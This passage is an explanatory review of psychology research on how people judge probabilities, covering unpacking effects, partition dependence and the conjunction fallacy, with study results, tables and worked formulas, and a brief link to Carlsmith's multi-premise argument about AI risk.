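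This matters for anyone who estimates a risk by listing the ways it could happen. Mentioning ten ways in one question might change the answer by a few percentage points, but asking for a probability for each and adding them up could easily double it, because the excess in each estimate adds to the total.

Naming parts of an event within a single question can raise or lower the probability people give. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 2004 experiment in which people judged death from disease to be less likely when the question named pneumonia, an uncommon cause, and then diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases.

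## Experiments in which listing possibilities lowers the probability

In 1999, the psychologist Constantinos Hadjichristidis and four co-authors found that students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Support theory rules out this result. Researchers call the effect superadditivity because people judge the whole to be more probable than its parts together.

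The pneumonia question is from one of the experiments in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004), which varied how typical the named examples were. Naming typical examples, such as England and France for European countries, left probability judgments unchanged, but naming atypical ones lowered them. This challenged support theory, which Rottenstreich had helped Tversky revise in 1997.

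### How large the fall is

*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports an earlier experiment that shows the size of the effect. In it, 162 British and American students read a series of short descriptions. One described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. For others, the question included a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Two more groups answered the question without examples, but first spent a minute memorising a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses".

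| Where the example appeared | Typical example | Atypical example |
|---|---|---|
| In the question | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| Only in the word list | 55.1% | 55.0% |

Students who saw no example gave 56.2% on average. Naming an atypical example lowered the average judgment by almost 12 points, and none of the other versions changed it by much more than one point. The averages cover only seven descriptions, so the size of the effect could easily change with other questions.

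The word lists test whether having an example in mind is enough to lower a probability judgment. Students who had just memorised "horses" were very unlikely to have forgotten the word, but their judgments didn't fall. The example seems to matter only when it is part of the question.

### Added to the rest or in place of it

Sloman and colleagues proposed that people interpret descriptions narrowly, judging a whole category by the typical examples that come to mind. For "death from a disease", these are typical diseases. When the question names pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, people judge the category mostly by these three instead of the common fatal diseases they would otherwise have thought of. Support theory assumes instead that people add the named examples to those they already had in mind.

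Suppose "death from a disease" makes someone think of heart disease and cancer, with supports of 5 and 4, and the alternative has a support of 6. The judged probability is 9/15, or 60%. Now the question also names cirrhosis, which has a support of 1. If the person adds cirrhosis to the other two, the probability rises to 10/16, or about 63%. If they consider it in place of cancer, the probability falls to 6/12, or 50%.

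On this account, naming typical examples doesn't change the judged probability because people would have thought of them anyway. Naming an atypical example lowers the probability if it has less support than the example it displaces, and raises the probability if it has more. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, report that Sloman and colleagues confirmed both effects. The evidence for the rise looks thinner, though. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, trace it to a single question in that work, which named staple guns as an example of guns sold in hardware stores. Many people wouldn't count a staple gun as a gun until they read the question, so naming it may simply have widened the category.

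Estimates of time follow a similar pattern. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking estimates of task duration*, found that naming parts of a complex task could lengthen people's estimates, shorten them or leave them unchanged. The effect depended on how typical the parts were and when they came in the task. Naming a long, atypical part lengthened the estimate.

Naming one possibility can make people overlook others only if the description leaves some unnamed. This may explain why Rottenstreich and Tversky found in 1997 that listing possibilities raised the probability. Besides the homicide question, they used one about a criminal trial. People gave a higher probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to the trial not ending in a guilty verdict. Both questions listed every possibility, and the trial question mentioned a hung jury, which people may well have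 overlooked otherwise. However, Hadjichristidis and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted a rise in three problems and found it in two.

One repair to support theory that the 2001 paper also suggests is to let people average the supports of the examples instead of adding them. Rottenstreich and two co-authors had described a woman called Linda as outspoken, socially conscious and single. "Linda is a journalist" then had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", which is possible if people average but not if they add. If "journalist" has a support of 6 and "realtor" a support of 2, the average is 4, which is less than the support for "journalist" alone. This pattern disappeared when the question was about a randomly selected American, whom people can't compare with a stereotype. People may therefore average when they judge by resemblance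 and add when they judge by frequency.

### Where a mental search starts

Dasgupta and colleagues use one model of how people search their minds to explain why listing possibilities can raise or lower a judged probability. At each step, a person has one possibility in mind and considers switching to another. They always switch if the new possibility is more probable, and otherwise switch with a probability equal to the new possibility's probability divided by the current one's. For example, they would switch to a possibility with a probability of 8% half the time from one with 16%, and always from one with 2%. The judged probability of a category is the share of steps the person spends on possibilities inside it.

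After enough steps, that share approaches the correct probability wherever the search began. But people take few steps, so the starting point affects their judgment. Suppose they judge the probability that a patient with fever, nausea and fatigue has a gastrointestinal disease. If the question includes stomach cancer, an unlikely cause, they start there but soon move on, often to a disease outside the category. If it includes food poisoning, a likely cause, they tend to stay there, and they judge the probability to be higher.

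Dasgupta and colleagues tested the model with an imaginary game. A friend names one object in a scene, such as a table, and the player judges how likely the scene is to contain something else, such as an object starting with C. Some questions gave typical examples (chair, computer, curtain), some gave atypical ones (cannon, cow, canoe) and some gave none. Among 59 people, typical examples raised the judged probability and atypical ones lowered it. The examples can't have worked by widening the category, because nobody doubts that "chair" starts with C.

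A second experiment, with 180 people, reused the same examples with different objects. For instance, a crosswalk is typical of a scene with a road but not of one with a sink. Atypical examples again lowered the judgments, but this time typical ones had no reliable effect. In two further experiments, people had only five seconds to answer or had to remember digits while answering, and typical examples raised the judgments while atypical ones lowered them. Across the four experiments, atypical examples lowered the judgments every time, and typical ones raised them in three.

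Dasgupta and colleagues found that listing typical examples raised the judged probability, while Sloman and colleagues found no rise. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their time limits explain the difference, because people with more time think of the typical examples unaided. Their own tests of this idea gave mixed results. Quicker answers showed a larger rise but no reliably larger fall, while remembering digits enlarged the fall but not the rise. The results with word lists from 2001 are also hard for the model to explain. If a search that starts from horses lowers the judgment, memorising the word "horses" just beforehand might be expected to have some effect, but it had none.

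### Similar and varied examples

The examples also matter as a set. In the study of diversity effects, Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked Italians about 12 events, such as a businessman travelling to a European city in the next month. Some people read a question that named Warsaw, Budapest and Prague, while others read one that named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Both versions ended with "some other European city". The researchers had used pilot tests to match the two sets for typicality and probability.

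The varied examples produced higher judgments than the similar ones. The averages were 55% and 49% in a small first experiment, and 54% and 49% in a second with 131 people. A third experiment, in which 494 people each judged one event, found a gap of about 5 percentage points. In the first experiment, a group that saw no examples gave an average judgment between those of the other two groups.

People who read about Warsaw, Budapest and Prague might think the question is only about Eastern Europe, in which case a lower answer would be correct. To check, the researchers asked another 102 people whether particular facts, such as a trip to Stockholm, would make the prediction come true. People who had read the similar examples made more mistakes for three of the 12 categories, but the effect of diversity was no weaker for the other nine.

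A lottery experiment was even harder to misunderstand. Participants imagined someone who holds every ticket above number 50 in a draw from 1 to 100, which gives a 50% chance of winning. On a six-point scale, they rated a win as more probable when the question named tickets 57, 74 and 89 "or any other" (3.98 on average) than when it named 70, 72 and 74 (3.68).

The researchers expected varied examples to raise judgments by reminding people of more of the category. People who saw them then listed items from slightly more subcategories, but this didn't explain their higher judgments, and the cause remains unknown.

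### Longer descriptions and smaller numbers

Listing examples of an event can lower its judged probability even when the examples are good ones. Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) reports six studies in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details readily in mind. They argue that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. For example, people already know that an even roll of a die means a 2, a 4 or a 6, so listing the numbers only makes the description harder to take in.

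This complicates the claim that typical examples make no difference, since typical examples are the ones people already have in mind. Naming them may make them more prominent but also make the description harder to process, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

Something similar may happen when people think of the details themselves. Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, found that consumers who imagined reasons for a product to fail judged failure more likely than those who imagined none. But as they imagined more, their judgments levelled off and then fell.

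Karmarkar and Kupor found another reversal, which they called the unlikelihood effect, in 13 experiments that gave participants the probabilities. In one, the stated chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was always 58%. Some participants read that one species of flea accounted for all of it, while others read that seven species accounted for roughly 8% each. The second group judged infection to be less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor concluded that the small numbers had prompted thoughts that the outcome was unlikely.

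Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the data and found that a minority of participants accounted for much of the difference. Most people who read about seven species still answered near 58%, but a few gave very low answers. When they repeated the experiment and asked participants to explain their answers, the explanations showed that some people had averaged the seven numbers instead of adding them. Those who mentioned the 58% showed no effect. In later versions, showing participants a pie chart reduced the effect, and giving them a similar sum beforehand removed it.

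Confusion doesn't fully explain the effect. In another scenario, a vitamin deficiency could harm the immune system through any of 21 proteins, each with a probability of 2% to 8%. People who read this list had to work out the total of 96% themselves, and they gave much lower judgments than people who read only the total, even with a pie chart. These experiments are a good reason not to present a risk as a long list of small percentages. They are weaker evidence about people who come up with the percentages themselves, because much of the error comes from combining numbers that somebody else provided.

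### Complementary judgments that total less than 100%

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz reported a different failure in 1999. When people separately judged the probabilities of two hypotheses, exactly one of which had to be true, their answers added up to less than 100% if there was little support for either.

Someone who knows almost nothing about two lakes, except that one is deeper, might give a 40% probability to the first being deeper because they can think of nothing in its favour, and 40% to the second for the same reason. These probabilities add up to 80%, whereas support theory predicts a total of 100%, and the noise model predicts 100% on average.

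A later extension of support theory allows people to treat the focal hypothesis differently from its alternative. In the experiments behind it, complementary judgments totalled less than 100% in some cases and more in others, and the revised equation predicted them better than the original did. A simple way to express the idea is to multiply the alternative's support by a weight, v:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + v × s(B))

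If the two supports are equal and v is 1.5, each hypothesis gets 40% and the total is 80%. If v is 0.5, each gets about 67% and the total is about 133%. The original rule sets v to 1.

Evidence cited by Costello and Watts, along with *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which extends Zhu and colleagues' model, suggests that totals far from 100% are unusual. These results don't refute Macchi and colleagues, because an average of 100% could result from a shortfall on obscure questions and an excess on familiar ones. But they suggest that the shortfall is confined to questions about which people know very little.

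### When to expect a rise or a fall

A longer description should lower a single probability judgment when the examples it names are weaker than the ones people would have thought of anyway. It should raise the judgment when the named examples are stronger, and change it little when they are much the same.

| What the description names | Expected effect | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, atypical examples and "some other" | Fall | Firm: several studies, with different kinds of question |
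| Typical examples and "some other" | Little or no change | Fair: a rise appeared in three of four experiments with time limits |
| A likely possibility that people tend to overlook | Rise | Moderate: it appeared in only a few problems |
| Details that everyone already has in mind | Possibly a fall | Tentative: six studies in a single paper |
| Varied examples instead of similar ones | About 5 points higher | Fair: consistent results from one team, but no known cause |

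The rule applies only when people answer one question with one probability. When they judge the parts separately, the probabilities usually add up to more than the probability they give the whole, whichever parts are used.

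## Experiments on how the set of possible answers is divided

A question can change people's estimates without naming any examples, by suggesting how many possible answers there are. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed this by asking about the same event in two ways. In one version, they asked how likely it was that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", and in the other, how likely it was that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

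A partition divides all the possible outcomes into classes that don't overlap. Someone who knows nothing that favours one class over another would give each of n classes the same probability, 1/n, which is called the ignorance prior. For Sunday, it is 1/2, or 50%, under the yes-or-no wording and 1/7, or about 14%, under the which-one wording. Partition dependence is the tendency of people's judgments to move towards the ignorance prior, and so to vary with the number of classes.

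For days of the week, 1/7 is a better starting point than 1/2, because giving each day 1/2 would make the total 350%. Many questions have no such natural division. An analyst can divide next year's possible share prices into two ranges or ten, so giving each range an equal probability could mean starting from 1/2 or 1/10.

### The first experiments

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of the 2003 experiments and listed the original results. In the first experiment, 94 people judged the probability of three events: Sunday having the week's highest noon temperature at O'Hare airport, the University of Illinois winning a women's lacrosse title, and General Motors' shares rising more than any others in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies. Under the yes-or-no wording, 19% of answers were 1/2 and 19% matched 1/n. Under the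 which-one wording, 8% were 1/2 and 49% matched 1/n.

To test whether the which-one wording makes any event seem less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the week's hottest day would fall on a weekday. Weekdays are five of the seven classes, so here the which-one wording has the higher ignorance prior, 5/7 or 71%. Answers averaged 72% with the which-one wording and 61% with the yes-or-no wording.

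The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. In another experiment, 73 people read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants. They also read part of a reference for one applicant, K.T., which called her cheerful, bright and hard-working but somewhat set in her ways. The median probability they gave for her getting an offer was 40% under the yes-or-no wording and 23% under the which-one wording. The 10% starting point behind the which-one wording is real information about the applicants, so being drawn towards 50% is a worse mistake here than it would be if people knew nothing.

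Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the effect extends to decisions. They offered 144 people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if General Motors' shares rose the most that day. The bet is worth more than $10 on average only if its chance of winning exceeds 20%, so it looks attractive to someone who puts that chance at 1/2 and poor to someone who puts it at 1/30. Under the yes-or-no wording, 23% of people chose the bet, compared with 11% under the which-one wording.

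### A weighted compromise

The simplest published equation for partition dependence is a weighted average. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, traces it to Clemen and Ulu's 2008 work on interior additivity:

judged probability = (1 − w) × (probability based on the evidence) + w × (ignorance prior)

The weight w runs from 0, for someone who relies only on the evidence, to 1, for someone who relies only on the number of classes. Suppose a forecast alone would lead someone to give Sunday a 20% chance of being the hottest day, and w is 0.4. The yes-or-no wording gives 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50%, or 32%. The which-one wording gives 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 14.3%, or about 18%.

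With two classes, this is the noise model's formula, where w equals 2d. If people judge each of the seven days with a separate yes-or-no question and w is 0.4, the judgments add up to 60% + 7 × 20%, or 200%. If they keep all seven classes in mind for each judgment, the judgments add up to 100%.

Misreading one's memories always pulls an estimate towards 50%, whereas the other account has estimates pulled towards the ignorance prior, 1/n, which changes with the partition. The weather questions don't clearly distinguish these accounts, because if the which-one wording merely helped people make fewer errors, it would also lower the estimate for Sunday and raise the one for weekdays, as Fox and Rottenstreich found. A better test would use an event whose probability, on the evidence, is some way from 1/n.

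*Between Ignorance and Truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006) reports such a test. People watched a series of objects, such as coloured shapes, in which some colours and shapes appeared more often than others. They then judged how likely each colour or shape was. Their answers fell between the frequency they had seen and the ignorance prior, which gives each colour or shape an equal probability. If red appears 40% of the time, for example, judgements are pulled towards 50% when there are two colours but towards 25% when there are four, which a constant pull towards 50% can't explain.

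So the bias persisted even when people had observed the frequencies directly. It was smaller among people who were more confident about what they had learned, except when the number of classes was especially obvious. The number of classes did not need to be obvious while people watched the objects, only when they gave their answers.

### Knowing the subject and knowing about probability

To help organisations make choices, decision analysts often list all the possible outcomes and ask an expert for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that the expert starts by giving every outcome an equal probability, then adjusts too little for how the outcomes differ.

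They tested this in five studies. The first two found partition dependence both for separate events and for continuous variables, such as prices or temperatures, which the analyst has to cut into ranges. The next two found that people who knew more about a subject showed less bias. In the last, leading experts in decision analysis also showed this bias.

These results fit the equation. Knowing the subject gives people evidence to use instead of equal shares, which lowers w. Training in probability doesn't supply that evidence, although one might expect it to make people suspicious of a list someone else drew up.

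### The 2025 replication

Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online. Each participant answered every question in only one of the two wordings. They replaced Illinois with Michigan and General Motors with IBM, because Illinois had left the lacrosse league and General Motors had left the index. They also told participants that the league had seven teams.

The table gives the average answers. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The last column gives the weight w that would produce each difference, calculated from the averages with the equation above.

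| Event (ignorance priors: yes-or-no, which-one) | Average, yes-or-no | Average, which-one | Effect size | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day (50%, 14%) | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.25 | 15% |
| Michigan wins the title (50%, 14%) | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.15 | 8% |
| IBM's shares rise the most (50%, 3%) | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.08 | 4% |
| The hottest day is a weekday (50%, 71%) | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.48 | 47% |
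| K.T. gets a job offer (50%, 10%) | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.40 | 31% |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, but the one for IBM is too small to distinguish from chance. The lacrosse difference is statistically significant in a comparison of ranks but not in a comparison of averages. The two strongest results, for the weekday and the job offer, are significant on both tests.

The effects were mostly smaller in the replication than in 2003. Ding and Feldman estimate the original effect sizes at 0.55 for the first three questions combined, 0.87 for the weekday question and 0.47 for the job offer. Only the job offer effect was about as large in the replication. The original estimates came from small groups and were very uncertain. Ding and Feldman had decided in advance to call the replication successful if at least three of the four studies found effects in the same direction as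 the originals, and three did. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as "mixed", and both descriptions seem fair.

One reason for the small effects is that people can choose a partition other than the one the wording suggests. Under the yes-or-no wording, 34% of the answers about Sunday were within five percentage points of 1/7, while only 19% were that close to 1/2. For IBM, 41% of answers were within five points of 1/30 under either wording. Many people apparently thought of seven days or 30 companies whichever question they read. The implied weights are therefore probably too low, because they are calculated as if everyone adopted the suggested partition. They also differ a lot between two questions about the same week's weather, so a single weight for each person or subject is too simple.

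The order of the questions may also have mattered. Among people who saw the IBM question first, the averages were 22% and 14%, but those who had already answered other questions showed no difference. Ding and Feldman think order had very little influence. Still, earlier answers can plausibly affect later ones, and *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) includes both this effect and partition dependence in its model of experts' answers.

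The betting result failed to replicate. In the replication, 21% of people chose the risky option under the yes-or-no wording and 24% under the which-one wording, a slight difference in the opposite direction to the original. Some of the original participants could win the money but nobody in the replication could, so the two tests weren't quite the same. Evidence about other choices is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Fox and colleagues, how sweets were grouped into bowls affected which ones people picked. One later team found this effect and another did not.

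Ding and Feldman also asked about the opposite of each event, such as Sunday not being the hottest day. The wording changed these answers too, and in nine of the ten cases the average probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to between 97% and 102%. Two people can therefore disagree because they read different wordings, even if each person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The exception was IBM under the which-one wording, where the total was about 94%. Macchi and colleagues found a similar shortfall for questions about which people know very little.

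### Ranges and noncommittal answers

In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) found that when people gave a range instead of a single probability, the lower and upper limits also depended on the partition. When the wording conflicted with the correct partition, though, some people widened their range to cover both, as someone torn between 14% and 50% could do by giving both numbers. A range can therefore reveal that someone is unsure how to divide up the question.

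Suleymanov proposes that the bias enters when people report their beliefs. In this model, a person has a definite private probability for each class and wants to report something close to it, but also prefers to stay noncommittal. The most noncommittal answer is an even spread, which has the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The best compromise is to raise each private probability to a power, λ, and then divide by the total so that the answers sum to 100%:

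reported probability of a class = (private probability)^λ / (sum of the same quantity over all the classes)

If λ is 1, people report exactly what they believe. If λ is 0, they give every class the same probability. Suppose someone believes there is a 70% chance that the S&P 500 will end the year above 7,000, a 20% chance that it will end between 6,500 and 7,000, and a 10% chance that it will end lower. With λ at 0.5, they report about 60% for "above 7,000" if the only other option is "below 7,000", and about 52% if the question splits the lower range in two at 6,500.

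*Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* expresses the same rule as odds between two possibilities. When the power is 0.5, evidence that favours one side by 4 to 1 leads to a judgment of 2 to 1.

The power rule and the weighted average give similar results for moderate probabilities but very different results for rare events. If someone privately gives an event a 0.1% chance and the question is yes-or-no, a weighted average with w at 0.5 gives 25%, while the power rule with λ at 0.5 gives about 3%. The power rule is more believable here, since few people who thought an event almost impossible would say it had a 25% chance.

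Suleymanov tested the model on data from a coin-flipping experiment. With a single value of λ, the model fitted the answers better overall than the assumption that people reported their beliefs accurately, but worse for some partitions. It fitted the data well when λ could vary with the partition. Suleymanov suggests that λ may vary because people are more confident about some divisions of a question than others. Letting λ vary also makes the model harder to refute, a problem it shares with the version of support theory in which every residual has its own weight.

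Suleymanov proves that preferring an even spread is mathematically equivalent to being drawn towards the ignorance prior. Even a perfect fit therefore wouldn't show that people are holding back what they really think, because people who start with equal shares and adjust too little could give the same answers. Researchers have also found partition dependence in choices where holding back a belief could cost people money, which seems to favour insufficient adjustment as the explanation.

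### Counting classes and naming possibilities

Changing the number of classes can shift judgments without reminding people of a possibility they had overlooked. People already know that Tuesday might be the hottest day, and splitting a range of share prices at 6,500 doesn't bring an unfamiliar price to mind.

Many experiments change both the number of items on a list and what those items are. If the hospital doctors had simply divided the probability equally among the items, they would have given 33% to the short list's residual and 67% to the four matching items on the long list. Their actual answers, 50% and 69%, could reflect the number of items, the illnesses listed, or both.

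Fox and Clemen argue that earlier explanations, including the idea that people overlook whatever a fault tree leaves out, can't fully account for partition dependence. But the number of main branches explains why splitting one in two made that type of failure seem more important. It then had two of eight equal shares instead of one of seven. This also explains why adding detail within the branches had little effect, since the number of main branches didn't change.

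But counting can't fully explain the fault tree results either. With three branches missing, four remained, so the ignorance prior for "all other problems" was 25%. People gave it only 14%, although answers about the full tree implied 47%. A pull towards the ignorance prior can't bring the estimate down that far, even if it also affected the answers about the full tree. People must also have overlooked the missing causes or given them too little weight.

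Counting affects conditional probabilities too. Fox and Levav argue in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people typically divide the possibilities into classes they treat as interchangeable, remove those that the new information excludes, and count what is left. This works when the remaining classes are equally likely, but it gives the wrong answer in the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks a door, and a host who knows where the prize is opens a different, empty one. Two doors remain, so counting gives the contestant's door a probability of 1/2. The correct answer is still 1/3, because the host could always find an empty door to open. Fox and Levav found that irrelevant information, small changes of wording and the grouping of events affected people's answers to conditional questions. Carlsmith's premises about AI are also conditional questions, and their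 yes-or-no form suggests an ignorance prior of 50% for each.

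## Experiments on events that need several things to happen

Support theory grew out of questions about events that can happen in any of several ways, but Carlsmith's catastrophe happens only if all six of his premises come true. Psychologists have separately studied events that need several things to happen, which they call conjunctions. They have mainly found that people judge a conjunction to be more likely than their own probabilities for its parts imply.

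### Bets on coloured marbles

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles such as these, in which players put each marble back before drawing again:

| Bag | What wins | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% red | One draw, red | 50% |
| 90% red | Seven draws, all red | 48% |
| 10% red | Seven draws, at least one red | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red, so they chose the worse bet both times. The chances differ by only two percentage points in each choice, so the mistakes would have cost them little. But if people couldn't tell such similar bets apart, they should have split about evenly.

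Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of a compound event's probability stay too close to the probabilities of its components. Drawing seven reds in a row seems likely because each draw has a 90% chance of being red, and drawing at least one red in seven tries seems unlikely because each draw has only a 10% chance. Other studies of gambles and probability judgments found the same pattern.

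People can therefore overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed, which is the same mistake as underestimating the chance that something will go wrong. If a plan has seven independent stages, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails is 52%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that imagining scenarios leads to this mistake, because it favours outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways.

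### A cause that makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the first to happen. But the average estimate was 0.47% among people asked about both the invasion and the suspension, and 0.14% among those asked only about the suspension.

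Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In a similar study, 245 students gave a 2.2% probability to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. The forecasters' threefold difference is smaller than it sounds, because they answered on a nine-point scale where 0.1% and 0.5% were neighbouring options. Their average answers differed by about one option, though the more specific event still got the higher probability.

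The added cause narrows the event, but it also shows people a way the event could happen that they may not have considered. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. In one problem, police were investigating a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and 23% of students thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. When the question added that he killed the employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% thought so.

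Conjunctions can also seem likely because they fit a stereotype. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is about Linda, the outspoken, socially conscious woman from the question about journalists and realtors. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". When the description was only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone correctly ranked the second statement as more probable.

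Some people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist, in which case their ranking could be correct. That reading is much less natural for the forecasters, who each saw only one version of the question. Bets on a die with four green faces and two red ones also avoid the problem. Of 59 people, 63% preferred betting on the sequence red, green, red, red, red, green to betting on the same sequence without the final green. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but its mix of colours looks more typical of the die.

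### Averaging instead of multiplying

A simpler explanation is that people average the probabilities of the parts. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, proposed a weighted average in which the less likely part counts for more:

judged P(A and B) = β × (smaller probability) + (1 − β) × (larger probability)

The weight β lies between 0.5 and 1, and later studies estimate it at about 0.8. If A has a probability of 50% and B has a probability of 80%, the formula gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%, or 56%. If A and B are independent, the correct probability that both happen is 40%.

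The difference grows with longer chains. Suppose an outcome needs three steps, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, each given the steps before it. The table compares the correct answer with two kinds of average, first for these three steps and then with a fourth step that has a probability of 0.8. The last column assumes that people apply the formula to the first two steps, then combine the result with the next step, and so on.

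| Steps | Product | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 72% | 85% | 82% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 22% | 67% | 40% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 | 17% | 70% | 48% |

The outcome can't be more likely than its least likely step, which is 30%, but both averages are higher than that. The fourth step makes the outcome less likely but raises both averages. Adding a likely detail will therefore make a story more convincing to someone who averages.

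Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested the formula on events whose probabilities they knew. They had 29 students watch marbles being drawn from five boxes, then estimate the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes. The estimates for single draws were 3 or 4 percentage points too high on average, but those for pairs were 17 or 18 points too high. About half of the estimates for pairs were higher than the same student's estimate for one of the two draws. After watching more draws, students became better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones but overestimated pairs by as much as before.

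In a second experiment, some students could see their own estimates for the single draws while they judged the pairs. They overestimated the pairs by 8 points on average, compared with 20 points for students who relied on memory. The weighted average predicted the answers better than multiplication for 18 of the 21 students who relied on memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates. People are apparently more likely to multiply when they can see their estimates, though many still don't.

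Random error is a less convincing explanation. With a constant error rate, the noise model predicts that people will sometimes judge a pair to be more likely than one of its parts, but not on average. If chance caused most of these mistakes, students whose answers varied more should have made more of them. Nilsson and colleagues found no such relationship in their first experiment. In the second, six of the students who could see their estimates made the mistake more than 90% of the time by the end, and their answers were very consistent between rounds.

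Sundh and Denrell point out in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* that when people know the probabilities of the parts only roughly, a weighted average can track the true probability of the conjunction more closely than a product does. The average ranks conjunctions well but gives probabilities that are too high.

People don't always average the probabilities. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, asked about a production line with four independent steps. If the chances of an error at the four steps are 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the chance of at least one error is 7.8%. Adding the four risks gives 8%, which is nearly right, while averaging them gives 2%. In three experiments, people used various shortcuts based on adding, and rarely multiplied except in the simplest cases.

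Adding the risks of the steps gives a good estimate of the total risk only when those risks are small. For four steps that each have a 25% risk of error, adding gives 100%, but the correct answer is 68%. So people who add can overestimate the chance that something goes wrong, although Bar-Hillel's participants underestimated it. Juslin and colleagues describe a 1997 study of risks that build up over several years. Many participants added the yearly risks, others gave the risk for a single year or something close to it, and very few used the correct method.

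### Combining averages with causes

People make conjunction errors about as often when resemblance to a stereotype gives no guidance as when it does. Juslin and colleagues cite this finding against Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, and averaging explains it. But averaging can't be the whole explanation if people average only the separate probabilities of the events. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about Mr F., a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was whether Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. The separate probabilities were the same in both versions, so the link between age and heart attacks must have mattered.

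Another question was about Peter, a student runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds. Almost half of the 96 students ranked "a fast second half-mile and a mile in under four minutes" as more likely than either event alone. Averaging the probabilities of the two events can't produce this ranking, because an average of two numbers can't be higher than both.

The two explanations are compatible if people average the probability of one event with the conditional probability of the other. Suppose Peter has a 20% chance of a fast second half and a 15% chance of breaking four minutes, but a 70% chance of breaking four minutes given a fast second half. The correct probability of both is 14%. A weighted average of 20% and 70% can be 30%, which is higher than the probability of either event. Tversky and Kahneman similarly suggest that the probability of an effect given its cause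 raises people's estimate that both will happen. On this view, a strong link between two steps can make people forget that the first step may not happen.

People make similar mistakes about real future events. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, had 39 people judge 16 pairs of possible events, such as a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon within ten years and a substantial fall in terrorism over the same period. The average estimates were 39% for the attack, 27% for the fall in terrorism and 26% for both. If the events were unrelated, the last figure should have been about 11%. A nuclear attack presumably makes a fall in terrorism less likely, so it should have been even lower. For nine of the 16 pairs, the average estimate for both events together was higher than the average for the less likely event alone.

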